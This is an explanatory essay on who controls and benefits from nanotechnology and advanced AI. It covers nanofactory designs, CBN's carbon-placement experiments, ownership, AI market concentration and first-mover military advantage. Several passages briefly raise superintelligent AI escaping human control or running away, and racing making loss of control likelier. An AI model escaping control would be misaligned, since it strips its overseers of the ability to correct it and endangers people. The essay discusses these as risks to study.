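# Who controls nanotechnology and advanced AI, and who benefits

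## What would these technologies do, and what does it mean to control them?

General-purpose nanotechnology, also called molecular manufacturing or atomically precise manufacturing, is machinery that would build a wide range of products by placing atoms or molecules precisely. It does not yet exist. Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) far better than the best humans across nearly all fields. Enthusiasts for each make similar forecasts that goods, medicine and expertise would become so cheap to produce that scarcity would no longer limit most people's lives. Whether most people would share in that abundance depends on who builds the technology, who may use it, who collects the income and who can overrule the owners.

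### From single molecules to a factory on a desk

The nanotechnology half of the forecast comes largely from the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he began from the fact that coal and diamond differ in how their atoms are arranged, and argued that the same is true of sand and computer chips, and of diseased and healthy tissue. Existing industry handles atoms in bulk, by cutting, melting and mixing. Even chemists mostly stir molecules together in a liquid and let them collide, so they have little control over where a reaction happens. If a large molecule has a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface, a chemist can seldom remove a chosen one and attach something in its place.

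Drexler's remedy was a machine that would hold the large molecule still and press a small reactive one against the right spot. The reaction would be ordinary chemistry, and the machine would supply the position. Specialists now call this mechanosynthesis. His evidence that it could work came from living cells, where a molecular machine called the ribosome reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order given. Ribosomes make only protein chains, however. Drexler expected engineers to design new proteins that could build tougher machines, and those machines, which he named assemblers, would bond atoms into almost any stable pattern, a few at a time. One of the things an assembler could build is another assembler. (Scientists still dispute whether anyone can get from the ribosome to the assembler.)

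A single assembler would be too slow to make anything a person could hold. Phoenix (2003) calculated in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* that one device placing a million atoms per second would need more than a billion years to build a gram of product. Drexler's solution, in 1986, was to use vast numbers of assemblers together. He pictured them in a vat of milky fluid, where they would link up into the shape of a rocket engine, build it from dissolved chemicals and float away, in under a day and with almost no human attention.

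Drexler later gave up the swarm. The Foresight Institute, which he co-founded in 1986 to promote these ideas, gives two reasons: further analysis showed that free-floating assemblers were far from the most efficient method, and the thought of runaway swarms eating the landscape ("gray goo") had put many scientists off the subject. The nanofactory replaced the swarm. It would be a desktop machine, about the size of a microwave oven, that takes in pure industrial chemicals and puts out finished goods.

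Phoenix's design shows how such a machine might build objects from molecules. Each of its tiny fabricators makes a block 200 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Robotic arms join eight blocks into one block twice as wide, larger arms join eight of those, and so on. Nineteen rounds of joining produce an object 10.5 centimetres across, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004). The book describes a tabletop version that would weigh 10 kilograms or less without coolant, make 4 kilograms of product in three hours, and completely duplicate itself in as little as twelve hours. All of these figures assume a working fabricator, and Phoenix acknowledged that nobody had even a complete design for one.

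### The arithmetic of copying

A device's ability to copy itself matters more than its ability to build a rocket engine. Drexler estimated that a self-copying device would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, which he rounded up to a billion for safety. At a million atoms placed per second, each copy would take a thousand seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes to replicate. In ten hours, the original working alone would make 36 copies, but if every copy also made copies, there would be more than 68 billion devices.

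If a nanofactory and each of its copies make one copy a day, there will be 2ⁿ machines after *n* days, which is 1,024 after ten days, about a million after twenty, and about 1.07 billion after thirty. One copy a day is within the range of published designs. Phoenix's figure is half a day, and Hall (1999), in *Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing Systems*, arrived at about 28 hours for a simple system. That system would need 60 generations, or 69 days, to grow from one microscopic device to large-scale output.

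Doubling becomes hard to sustain soon after the billionth machine, and perhaps well before. At 10 kilograms each, a billion nanofactories weigh over 10 million tonnes. Half of that mass appears on the last day, so someone would have to refine and deliver more than 5 million tonnes of feedstock in time. If each machine took up one square metre, together they would cover more than 1,000 square kilometres. Ten days later they would cover 1.1 million, roughly the area of Ethiopia. They would also need electricity and somewhere to put their waste heat. Drexler made the same point about his own example, in which the copies would outweigh the Earth within two days if the bottle of chemicals didn't run dry first.

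Copying would end the scarcity of machines, but not of feedstock, energy or land. Those resources would still have owners, and so would the designs. This is one reason a technology that anyone could in principle duplicate might still leave some people with a great deal of power over others.

The speed of any of this is much less certain than the multiplication suggests. *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, starts from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. It estimates that an economy able to reproduce itself would double about once a year if labour were free. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses a case for doubling every week. It puts atomically precise manufacturing last in a sequence that begins with AI directing human workers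 and continues with robots that build robots. Thirty doublings take about eight hours at Drexler's 1986 rate, fifteen days at Phoenix's, seven months at a weekly rate and thirty years at an annual one. For the early stages, the annual figure deserves more weight because it draws on today's industries, while the fast figures are calculations about parts that do not exist. But the annual figure also depends on a large assumption, that labour is free.

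### What advanced AI has in common with a nanofactory

AI would supply the free labour. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do nearly all the work people do. Some writers mean only desk work, while others include physical work done through robots, so any claim about factories depends heavily on which definition is used. Superintelligence is usually defined as a system that can outperform any person in any task (Drexler, 2018, *Reframing Superintelligence*).

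Drexler thought that this definition led people to imagine a single artificial mind with its own plans. He expected instead a growing collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task, which together would cover everything people can do, including developing new services. A translation program, for example, might draw on deep knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives but only translate text. On this view, the pressing question is what the people and organisations using AI are trying to accomplish. Other writers fear that a superintelligent system could escape human control, which would make arguments about which humans should direct it irrelevant. Drexler's account does not rule that out, since he accepted that many useful services would be agents that plan and act, and that a badly supervised one could do serious harm.

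AGI and the nanofactory could each produce almost anything in their domains, including more of themselves, with little human labour. Unlike a loom, which makes only cloth, a nanofactory could make more nanofactories. An AI model's owner can copy the file and run it on more chips, and the model can also do research that leads to a better model. In 2018 Drexler already pointed to AI systems that designed neural networks, the core of modern AI, better than human designers did. AI's limits are similar to the nanofactory's, since every running copy needs hardware and electricity.

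The two technologies also complement each other. Advanced AI could work out which arrangements of atoms are worth making, such as a better engine, and nanotechnology could build them. The Foresight Institute therefore places general-purpose atomically precise manufacturing and AGI together at the centre of its account of the future.

### The promise, and an attempt to add it up

Proponents of nanotechnology make very large claims. Drexler wrote that assemblers would make almost anything from common materials without labour, and would replace smoking factories with "systems as clean as forests". The Foresight Institute also describes machines that would repair the body cell by cell, cure nearly every disease and make ageing optional, and it describes cheap access to space. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that aims to design and build such a machine, promises manufacturing that is clean,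 efficient, inexpensive and "entirely under human control".

Freitas and Merkle reasoned that manufactured goods could become about as cheap as wood and wheat, which are cheap because the plants copy themselves and do most of the work of production. They suggested that a very dense computer memory could eventually cost $1 to $1,000 per kilogram to manufacture. That figure excludes development and distribution, and a buyer could pay much more.

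Drexler also hoped that abundance would encourage cooperation. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), he argued that if humanity had a thousand times its present resources, cooperation would become a safer way to be reliably better off than fighting. A later essay of the same title concedes that one party's gain would still be another's loss when the resources were divided. The larger total weakens the incentive to fight over shares, provided that the parties understand the prospect in advance. A powerful party would then have less reason to take everything, but the argument offers a weaker party no means of preventing it.

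The most systematic assessment of the benefits and harms comes from outside the circle of enthusiasts. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, wrote the net value of atomically precise manufacturing to society as a sum:

V = G + ε + M + Σ + A + S + X

G stands for general material wealth, ε for the environment, M for military affairs, Σ for non-military surveillance, A for effects on AI, S for space travel, and X for anything else.

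Umbrello and Baum judged the environmental effect very large and positive, because cheap solar panels and cheap machines for drawing carbon dioxide out of the air might come close to solving climate change. Their paper describes solar power as uncompetitive with fossil fuels in most of the world, which is out of date and probably leads them to overestimate this benefit. The military effects could be large in both directions. Affordable precision weapons might persuade states to give up nuclear ones, but terrorists and rogue states could build arsenals that are small and easy to hide. Umbrello and Baum tentatively expected the good to outweigh the bad. They could not tell whether the effect on surveillance would be good or bad, because the same tiny cameras would serve a dictatorship and the citizens trying to film its police. They judged the effect on AI negative, since faster computers could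 shorten the time people have to make a self-improving AI safe. They considered space travel a large benefit but not an urgent one.

The total leans positive, mainly because climate change is well established and the harms are more speculative. However, Umbrello and Baum did not quantify the terms or account for how they affect one another. They said the total could turn negative if violence by rogue actors or a runaway AI is a larger risk than they assumed, and that no definitive conclusion was possible.

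Their discussion of material wealth bears most directly on who benefits, and it is the least settled part of the paper. They expect "modest benefits" at one point and "moderately large" ones at another. They argue that the benefits would be modest because an extra dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one, and the world will probably be richer by the time the technology arrives. But they make an exception for a radical concentration of wealth, which is the possibility at issue here. They also warn that licensing costs and restrictions could confine the machines to one class, and that people with no role in the new economy could end up poorer than before. V can't settle who benefits, because it is a sum over all humanity and could be positive even if most people lost.

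### Four kinds of control

"Control" in these debates covers at least four things. Access is permission to use the technology. Ownership is the right to the income from it. Direction is the power to decide what it does, and oversight is the power to check or overrule whoever holds the other three. One person or body may hold all four, or they may be divided among several.

Suppose a company called Corvane makes the only nanofactories in a country of 100 million households. Every household may have a machine, so access is universal. Materials and power cost $1 per kilogram of product, and Corvane adds a fee of $2. If each household makes 500 kilograms of goods a year, it pays $1,500, a small fraction of what the same goods used to cost. The fees come to $100 billion a year, all of which goes to the one family that owns Corvane. But the family can't decide what the machines make, because they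 accept only designs on a list kept by a ministry. The ministry therefore holds direction, though a court can order it to restore a design it has removed. One of Drexler's proposals for keeping the technology safe was to limit nanofactories to approved products.

Suppose parliament gives every citizen an equal share in Corvane. They all get some of the income, but the ministry can still remove radios from the list before an election. Or suppose parliament leaves the shares alone and abolishes the court's power. Nobody pays more or loses a machine the next morning, so the change might pass almost unnoticed until the ministry refused something that people badly wanted. Users of an AI model can be in much the same position, with cheap access to a system whose limits somebody else has set.

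The four kinds of control also depend on one another. The nanofactory itself is not on the ministry's list of approved designs. If the ministry approved it, one machine and its copies, doubling daily, could supply all 100 million households in 27 days. The family would then struggle to keep charging its fee unless it also owned the feedstock or could enforce a patent. Its $100 billion a year therefore depends on the ministry keeping the nanofactory off the list, which gives the family a strong reason to care who runs the ministry.

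## Who is building them now?

No real company is in Corvane's position, because nobody can build a nanofactory. The closest published work probably comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a small private firm in Ottawa, whose researchers can attach pairs of carbon atoms to chosen spots on a piece of silicon. The firm owns this technology, which may never leave the laboratory. Advanced AI is much further along. Several very large companies compete to sell it, and it is already in wide use.

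### Placing two carbon atoms

A scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip across a surface, close enough for electrons to cross the gap. The current depends on the distance, so a computer can use it to make a picture that shows single atoms. The tip can also push atoms around, and IBM researchers once used one to spell their company's name. Using the tip for chemistry is harder, because a reaction depends on exactly which atoms are at the end of the tip, and the operator usually doesn't know. Many ways of preparing a tip involve touching it to the surface, which rearranges those atoms at random.

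*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes an instrument that gets round the problem by swapping the tip and the sample. Its moving probe ends in a flat silicon crystal tens of nanometres across, and tall molecules stand on the surface opposite. Each molecule serves as a tip that images the crystal, so the researchers can see the atoms on the probe, pick one, and bring the same molecule up to react with it. They then use a fresh molecule to inspect the same spot.

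CBN's chemists designed the molecules for this job. Each has a rigid cage of carbon and germanium, three legs that attach it to the surface, and a head of two carbon atoms with an iodine atom on top. The iodine protects the carbon pair, which is highly reactive without it. In the first test, Barrera and colleagues used uncapped molecules to pull single hydrogen atoms off the probe, and succeeded in 27 of 28 trials. They applied no voltage during the reaction. Bringing the two surfaces closer together removed the energy barrier, and the hydrogen moved across.

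Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, then used the same kind of molecule to add carbon, at 4 kelvin (about −269 °C). A transfer goes like this:

1. A voltage pulse knocks two hydrogen atoms off the probe, leaving two silicon atoms with a free bond each.
2. Away from that spot, a higher voltage strips the iodine from a molecule.
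3. The operators line up the exposed carbon pair with the midpoint between the two free bonds and set the voltage to zero.
4. They push the surfaces together and pull them apart repeatedly, going 50 picometres deeper each time (less than half the length of the carbon pair) and taking a picture after every push.
5. At the right depth, one carbon atom bonds to one silicon atom. As the surfaces separate, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks, and the pair stays on the probe. It then folds over and bonds to the second silicon atom.
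6. The operators move to an unused molecule and photograph the result.

The fifth step happens too fast to watch, so the account of it comes from simulations. The pictures before and after agree with it.

Cowie and colleagues repeated the procedure to build a pattern of eight carbon atoms in four transfers. They ran each step many times to see how often it worked.

| Transfer | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
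|---|---|---|---|
| First carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Second pair, beside the first | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Lengthening one pair into a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Lengthening the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all four right on the first try is about 70%. In nine of the 24 failures, the molecule took a hydrogen atom from a neighbouring site instead of delivering its carbon. The largest pattern in the paper is an X made of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. Pairs placed this way stayed put for days to weeks at 4 kelvin.

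The hydrogen coating on the silicon matters a great deal. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same molecule on bare silicon. It delivered its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. They then redesigned the molecule to remove silicon, replacing the germanium atom with carbon and shortening the legs. The new version removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin (−196 °C), and the researchers used it to cut an L shape about ten atoms in size. When one operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, they removed it.

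### From eighteen atoms to a factory

These results are impressive but still very far from a nanofactory. The smallest building block in Phoenix's design is 200 nanometres across. A solid diamond cube of that size would contain about 1.4 billion atoms, so building it two atoms at a time would take about 700 million transfers. A single probe would need more than 1,300 years at one minute per transfer, but only 23 minutes at the million atoms per second that Phoenix assumed.

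Errors are just as serious. With a success rate of 93%, the chance of completing 100 transfers in a row is roughly one in a thousand. Finding and fixing mistakes helps, but so far the researchers have shown this only for stray silicon atoms, and every repair takes time. Once a molecule has transferred its carbon, the operators also have to find another that happens to be standing the right way up.

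All of this takes place in an ultra-high vacuum at temperatures far below any found in nature on Earth. Nobody has used the method to make a moving part. Nothing it makes helps to build another microscope, so the doubling that would make nanofactories so powerful has not begun.

### Who owns the laboratory

CBN Nano Technologies belongs to a family of businesses built around the Canadian Bank Note Company, which produces banknotes, passports and lottery systems. It bought a California firm's nanotechnology assets around mid-2018 and moved many of the researchers to Ottawa, according to the Ottawa Business Journal's *Ottawa nano-tech firm lands $40M from feds to manufacture better bills* (July 2019). It planned to start by selling security features that counterfeiters could not copy. The federal government contributed $40 million to the $220 million project, according to the Government of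 Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019). Gordon McKechnie, a senior executive at Canadian Bank Note, called it "a big gamble" and expected the company to show within a year or two that the idea was possible. The paper on hydrogen removal appeared more than six years later.

The laboratory's exact ownership is unclear. The Government of Canada called it a "sister company" of Canadian Bank Note, but Canadian Bank Note calls it a wholly owned subsidiary in a job advertisement. A company-sponsored notice in the Ottawa Business Journal, published after the previous chief executive died in October 2021, identifies Doug Arends as the chairman and owner of Canadian Bank Note. If the advertisement is right and Arends still owns the parent company, he also owns the laboratory. Taxpayers covered about 18% of the planned cost. When the government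 announced the funding, it promised 469 new jobs and more intellectual property developed in Canada, but did not mention a public share of the profits.

The firm also owns patents, including a Canadian patent by Freitas, Merkle and colleagues (2018), *Improved Systems and Methods for Mechanosynthesis*, granted in December 2023. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, whose designs for self-copying machines appeared earlier, also co-authored all three experimental papers. The patent has 56 claims. A broad one covers a system whose main elements are a surface carrying many molecular tips loaded with raw material and a device that transfers the material with atomic precision between those tips and an object under construction. Narrower claims cover three-dimensional objects, diamond-like materials, and surfaces with at least a thousand tips.

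A patent can claim more than anyone has done, and several of these claims describe objects built with at least 100 reactions, roughly ten times as many as the longest sequences in the papers. Canadian patents last only twenty years from filing, so this one should expire in March 2037. If a working nanofactory takes longer than that, the patent will give its owner no control over it, though later patents or secrets might. Blue and colleagues did not publish the data behind their paper, saying it is the company's intellectual property, but other academics may ask for it.

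That secrecy is also a reason to treat the results with some caution. Everyone who wrote the three papers works or has worked for CBN, which hopes to sell the technology. The counts of successes and failures are unusually detailed, and the simulated images match the real ones well, but a laboratory with no stake in the outcome should repeat the experiments.

### What the experiments settle

Scientists have argued for decades about whether anything like a nanofactory is possible. Drexler's best-known opponent was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, who debated him in print in 2003. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* (2026), an article from a cryonics publication sympathetic to Drexler, summarises Smalley's two main objections. The "fat fingers" objection was that a reaction involves too many atoms for a machine to control them all at once in such a small space. The "sticky fingers"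 objection was that a tool reactive enough to pick up a fragment would not reliably let it go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed a separate finger for every atom. He said a tool would position one reactive group, and the geometry would steer the reaction.

Drexler now has the stronger case on Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection, at least for one fragment on one material. The carbon pair detached from its tool 93% of the time on a properly prepared site. The much lower rate on bare silicon shows that Smalley had identified a real difficulty, but chemists can design around it.

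The evidence on fat fingers is more mixed. A single molecule worked without helpers, but neighbouring atoms still got in the way, as the stolen hydrogens show. Cowie and colleagues also suggest that some failures in the final transfer occurred because the carbon bonded to the neighbouring chain. Such accidents could become more common as structures get denser. The drop to 84% is consistent with this, although with only 32 attempts it could be chance.

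Smalley's objections were about chemistry, while Richard Jones, a British physicist, was more concerned about engineering. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on his blog Soft Machines from around 2005, Jones wrote that Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) contained no obvious errors and broke no physical laws. He also accepted Drexler's argument from living cells. But Drexler wanted to shrink the gears and bearings of ordinary mechanical engineering, and at that scale surfaces stick together strongly and heat keeps everything jiggling. Jones expected these problems to be worst in machines operating at room temperature. He also thought that many vital components in the book were "black boxes" without detailed designs.

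The CBN experiments barely weaken this argument, because cold and vacuum remove most of the conditions that worried Jones. Biostasis answers that a product need not be made in the conditions where it will be used, noting that factories make computer chips in vacuum chambers. This reply is fair for a chip but weaker for a desktop nanofactory, which is full of moving parts and would have to run in somebody's house.

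Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, made a simpler complaint in the comments under Jones's post, that nobody had yet carried out any of the mechanosynthetic steps in *Nanosystems*. Critics can no longer say that nobody has done mechanosynthesis, but Moriarty's wider point was that every material has its own surface chemistry. Success on silicon doesn't guarantee success on diamond, which CBN has not attempted in these papers.

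Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, reviewed the dispute around 2015 and found no scientific consensus. Most of the five people it interviewed thought some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle. The US National Academy of Sciences had found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the error rates, speed or energy efficiency of such a system. CBN has now measured some error rates but has given no comparable evidence on speed or energy use.

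The review also shows how hard it is to predict where progress will come from. Drexler and Jones, who agreed on little else, both favoured a "soft" route that starts with biological materials such as DNA. Moriarty was more enthusiastic about the "hard" route of moving atoms with microscopes, which CBN took. The experiments make it hard to argue that chemistry forbids mechanosynthesis, but they are much less useful for judging whether anyone can build a factory based on it.

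### Who holds the AI frontier

There is no doubt that AI exists, and its ownership is easier to see than that of nanotechnology. The best-known frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability of the day, are the American companies OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba compete with them and have often published open weights, the trained parameters of a model that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify. The lead among the American companies has changed hands repeatedly, and in one sense the industry is competitive.

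How concentrated it looks depends on which layer one measures. Economists often use the Herfindahl index, which squares each participant's share and adds up the results:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equal-sized participants that would produce the same concentration. The result for a single industry depends on whether we count companies, countries or suppliers. Suppose three companies split the market for frontier models equally. H is one third, equivalent to three companies. If two of them are in one country and the third is in another, H by country is five ninths, equivalent to 1.8 countries. If all three buy their chips from the same supplier, H for chips is 1, a monopoly.

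AI developers depend on a few companies for their chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the specialised chips used to train AI, although Google also designs its own. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of the advanced chips for both. It depends on lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company and the only commercial supplier of the most advanced kind. Any of these suppliers could slow several developers at once, which no developer can easily do to its rivals.

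But a chip supplier has no say in what a finished model will refuse to do. In the terms used earlier, the supplier mostly controls access and the developer controls direction. Governments can use the suppliers' power because each company must obey the laws of the country where it is based. Since 2022, the United States has used export controls to limit China's access to advanced chips.

Ownership of computing power complicates the picture further. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own enormous data centres and rent part of them to other companies, including AI developers. A table of capital spending would credit Amazon with a building full of chips even if Anthropic were using every one of them. Amazon collects the rent and could refuse to renew the lease, but Anthropic decides what to train. Spending figures are therefore a good guide to who can afford to stay in the race and a poor guide to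 who directs the models. (The developers' internal rules, which also affect direction, are a separate matter.)

Frequent changes of leader are weak evidence that power is dispersed. If three companies take turns in the lead, none can dictate terms to the other two, but everyone else still depends on the same three. Public rankings also omit models that a company has trained but not released, so the real lead may be larger than it appears.

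Open-weight models could weaken this control, depending on how far they lag behind closed ones. The usual measure of the lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a score on a test and the best open model matching it. If a closed model scored 60 in January and an open one matches it in July, the lag is six months. That figure can mislead, because when progress speeds up, a constant lag of six months hides a growing gap in ability. Developers also sometimes train models with well-known tests in mind, which makes a model look closer to the frontier than it is in ordinary use.

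Power remains unequal even when the lag is short. Running a large model for millions of users takes many chips, and their owners can still charge for them. Publication is also voluntary. A company that has released its previous models can keep the next one private, although it cannot recall copies already released.

### Could AI shorten the road to nanotechnology?

If advanced AI could solve the remaining problems of nanotechnology, whoever controlled the AI might end up controlling nanotechnology too. Davidson and MacAskill put atomically precise manufacturing last in their sequence of AI-driven changes, which implies that AI would help produce it. The CBN papers give some idea of how AI could help.

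AI could help design the molecules. Blue and colleagues changed one atom in the cage and shortened the legs, which turned an unreliable tool into one that did the same thing 163 times out of 163. There must be a vast number of other molecules worth considering, and a good AI system could search them faster than a team of chemists. It could also learn to read the microscope's images, a use of machine learning that the same paper mentions, and eventually run the instrument day and night.

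Something similar is starting in neighbouring fields. According to *ATLANT 3D Scales Atomic-Level Additive Manufacturing for Chips and AI*, the company Atlant 3D has launched a machine that deposits extremely thin layers of material, so researchers can make and test samples of materials proposed by an AI system. The machine does not do mechanosynthesis, and the claims for it come largely from the company. But it illustrates a loop in which AI might be useful, where software suggests what to make and a laboratory tests whether it works.

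The laboratory half of that loop may be the slow half. For the carbon pair to stay on the silicon, its bond to germanium has to break before its bond to silicon does. Blue and colleagues calculated the strengths of the two bonds as 5.213 and 5.184 electronvolts. They acknowledged that this difference of less than 1% was too small to predict the outcome confidently, so they had to run the experiment. More capable AI might calculate bond strengths more accurately, but somebody would still have to check the answers on a real surface, and CBN has the microscopes and the unpublished data. The only use of AI that Blue and colleagues report in preparing their paper was asking Microsoft Copilot to imitate peer reviewers' comments.

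The claim that AI will deliver nanotechnology is still conjecture, and what it would mean for control depends on the main obstacle. If that is design, a company with the best AI could overtake CBN without any previous work in the field. If it is laboratory work, whoever has the instruments, skilled staff and patents keeps the advantage.

A third possibility is that an AI company buys the laboratory. CBN's whole project had a budget of $220 million, while a large AI data centre can cost billions. Canadian Bank Note itself entered the field by buying another firm's assets. Its owner could refuse to sell, and the Canadian government can review foreign takeovers, but an AI company could use its money to gain control of nanotechnology well before AI had contributed much to the science.

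Outsiders might get little warning of dangerous capabilities. The experts Open Philanthropy interviewed around 2015 thought a close observer would be extremely unlikely to miss them approaching, unless there was a secret crash programme. But they said this before AI could do much research, and faster research would shorten the warning. CBN's papers reported removing one hydrogen atom in December 2025 and an 18-atom pattern in May 2026. Those are publication dates, and because the underlying data are private, nobody outside the company can tell how fast the work is moving.

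## Could whoever succeeds first dominate everyone else?

Secrecy about progress matters most if being first is decisive, and Drexler thought it would be. In chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation*, he argued that a state with the first working assembler could build an overwhelming military force at unprecedented speed. Ordinary rearmament takes years, partly because a state must first design weapons and build factories. Drexler expected assemblers to remove both delays. Engineers could design the weapons on computers before the first assembler worked. The assembler would then copy itself, and the copies would make the weapons.

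Drexler called whoever got there first the "leading force". He assumed there would be one, and that it would answer to one or more governments, because assemblers would matter so much militarily. In Chapter 12 he considers the alternatives to competing. If the democracies stopped their research, others would carry on. A worldwide ban would be very hard to verify, and enforcing one by conquest would risk nuclear war. He therefore wanted the democracies to stay ahead and to cooperate on defences against the new weapons, with each other and, where they could, with the Soviet Union. His plan relies on the democracies behaving well once they have a force that nobody can resist.

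The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument about AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to give its holder "complete world domination". Whether any project gets one depends on how long the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence takes, compared with the gap between the leading projects. If the transition takes days, the first project will probably finish before the second begins. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and if it takes months, either could happen. A project with a decisive advantage might use it to create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. A singleton could be a tyranny or a democratic world government.

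### What a head start is worth

The value of a lead depends on how fast the leader can grow. If one side starts L days before the other, and both double their output every d days, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/d)

The same head start can therefore be trivial or overwhelming:

| Doubling time | 120-day lead | 180-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.26 times | 1.41 times |
| 30 days | 16 times | 64 times |
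| 7 days | about 145,000 times | about 55 million times |

The formula makes several large assumptions. One is that both sides grow at the same rate. If the leader doubles every 30 days but a follower who starts 120 days later has better machines and doubles every 20, the follower catches up on day 360. The formula also assumes that the follower can't shorten L by stealing or copying the leader's work. Finally, it treats a lead in knowledge as a lead in production. If a laboratory finishes its nanofactory design four months early but then spends those four months looking for someone to refine the feedstock, it starts production with no lead.

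It also leaves out physical limits. Suppose two countries each have enough feedstock for about a billion nanofactories, the number of nanofactories in each doubles daily, and one country starts ten days before the other. The leader has 1,024 times as many until day 30, when its feedstock runs out. The follower's total keeps doubling, and the two are equal on day 40. In this example, the leader soon loses its advantage unless it uses that lead to attack or to take the follower's resources.

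### Why near-equals might fight

A leader in that position would have a strong reason to act quickly, and a follower who saw this coming would have a reason to act first. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland examined this problem in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper from around 1997. He thought advanced replicators might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes and reach the limits of available matter and energy within hours. Each generation of delay would roughly halve a country's forces relative to its rival's, so at fifteen minutes per generation, a country that started an hour late would be outnumbered sixteen to one. Gubrud thought an advantage of only a few to one might be enough for a successful first strike.

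Gubrud distinguished two kinds of instability in a confrontation. An arms race is unstable if surging ahead brings a real advantage, and fast copying would make that advantage very large. A crisis is unstable if there is a real advantage in striking first. Gubrud expected crisis instability to be worst at sea and in orbit, where the two sides' machines would mingle. As their numbers grew, opposing machines would be closer together and could hit each other sooner. An attacker could strike everywhere at once, while the victim's warning could travel no faster than light.

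Gubrud thought it unlikely that any nation would get a decisive lead, because reaching the goal a few years early would be very expensive and countries spending much less would not be far behind. But he thought governments would still fear that a rival might get one, and that this fear was the best reason to expect an arms race. He wanted states to agree on limits and intrusive inspections while they were at peace, starting with a ban on weapons in space.

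This argument depends heavily on the fifteen-minute figure. At the half-day copying time of Phoenix's nanofactory, a country that started an hour late would lose only about 6% of its relative strength. It would face odds of sixteen to one only if it started two days late. Two days is still very little time for a government to reach a decision, but it is enough time to make phone calls. If doubling took a year, the race would look more like ordinary industrial competition.

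### Nuclear weapons and the Gulf War

Modern versions of the leading-force argument often concern AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that superintelligence could quickly produce decades of progress in military technology. His example was the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people. If AI made military research ten times faster, a country that got that AI two or three years before its rivals could build a lead of that size.

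Gubrud had already objected to this use of the Gulf War. Iraq was an isolated country with few resources of its own, so we can learn little from its defeat about a war between near-equals. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. A leader who wanted to dominate China or the United States would have to destroy or block nearly all of that country's warheads, using weapons never tested against such an opponent.

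Gubrud thought that advanced nanotechnology might eventually let a country defend itself against nuclear attack. It could dig deep shelters for its whole population and build almost any number of interceptors, while insect-sized machines quietly disabled the other side's missiles. But a threatened country could respond by building more warheads. The world had made about 125,000 of them since 1945, and Gubrud thought nanotechnology could raise arsenals into the millions. Mike Treder added in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005) that trade also helps keep the peace, and that countries able to make everything at home would have less trade to lose.

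People writing about AI now have the same disagreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts expect AI to find hidden submarines or build a leak-proof missile defence. James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence were behind them. Others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Rendall and colleagues don't think anyone can settle the question, and compare people speculating about a superintelligence's weapons to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

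They are clearer about the danger of trying to dominate. A state that merely believes its deterrent is at risk may become quicker to fire in a crisis. It might also attack its rival's data centres before the rival gets too far ahead, although Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to doubt this. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, the attack might not work, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. They also warn that racing encourages developers to cut corners on safety, which makes losing control of the AI more likely.

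Nuclear deterrence seems the best reason to doubt that a lead of a few months would bring rapid military domination. However, it protects only the nine countries that have nuclear weapons and whichever allies they are willing to defend. Whoever is ahead could have enormous power over everyone else without testing that deterrence.

### Do rivals stay close behind?

A decisive lead also requires rivals to fall behind and stay behind. This has not happened in AI, since the leader keeps changing. But some economists and lawyers think the industry will end up with very few companies anyway. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, write that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue for government action against concentration throughout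 the industry.

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. If C is the cost of producing a quantity, and Q₁ and Q₂ add up to Q, then

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

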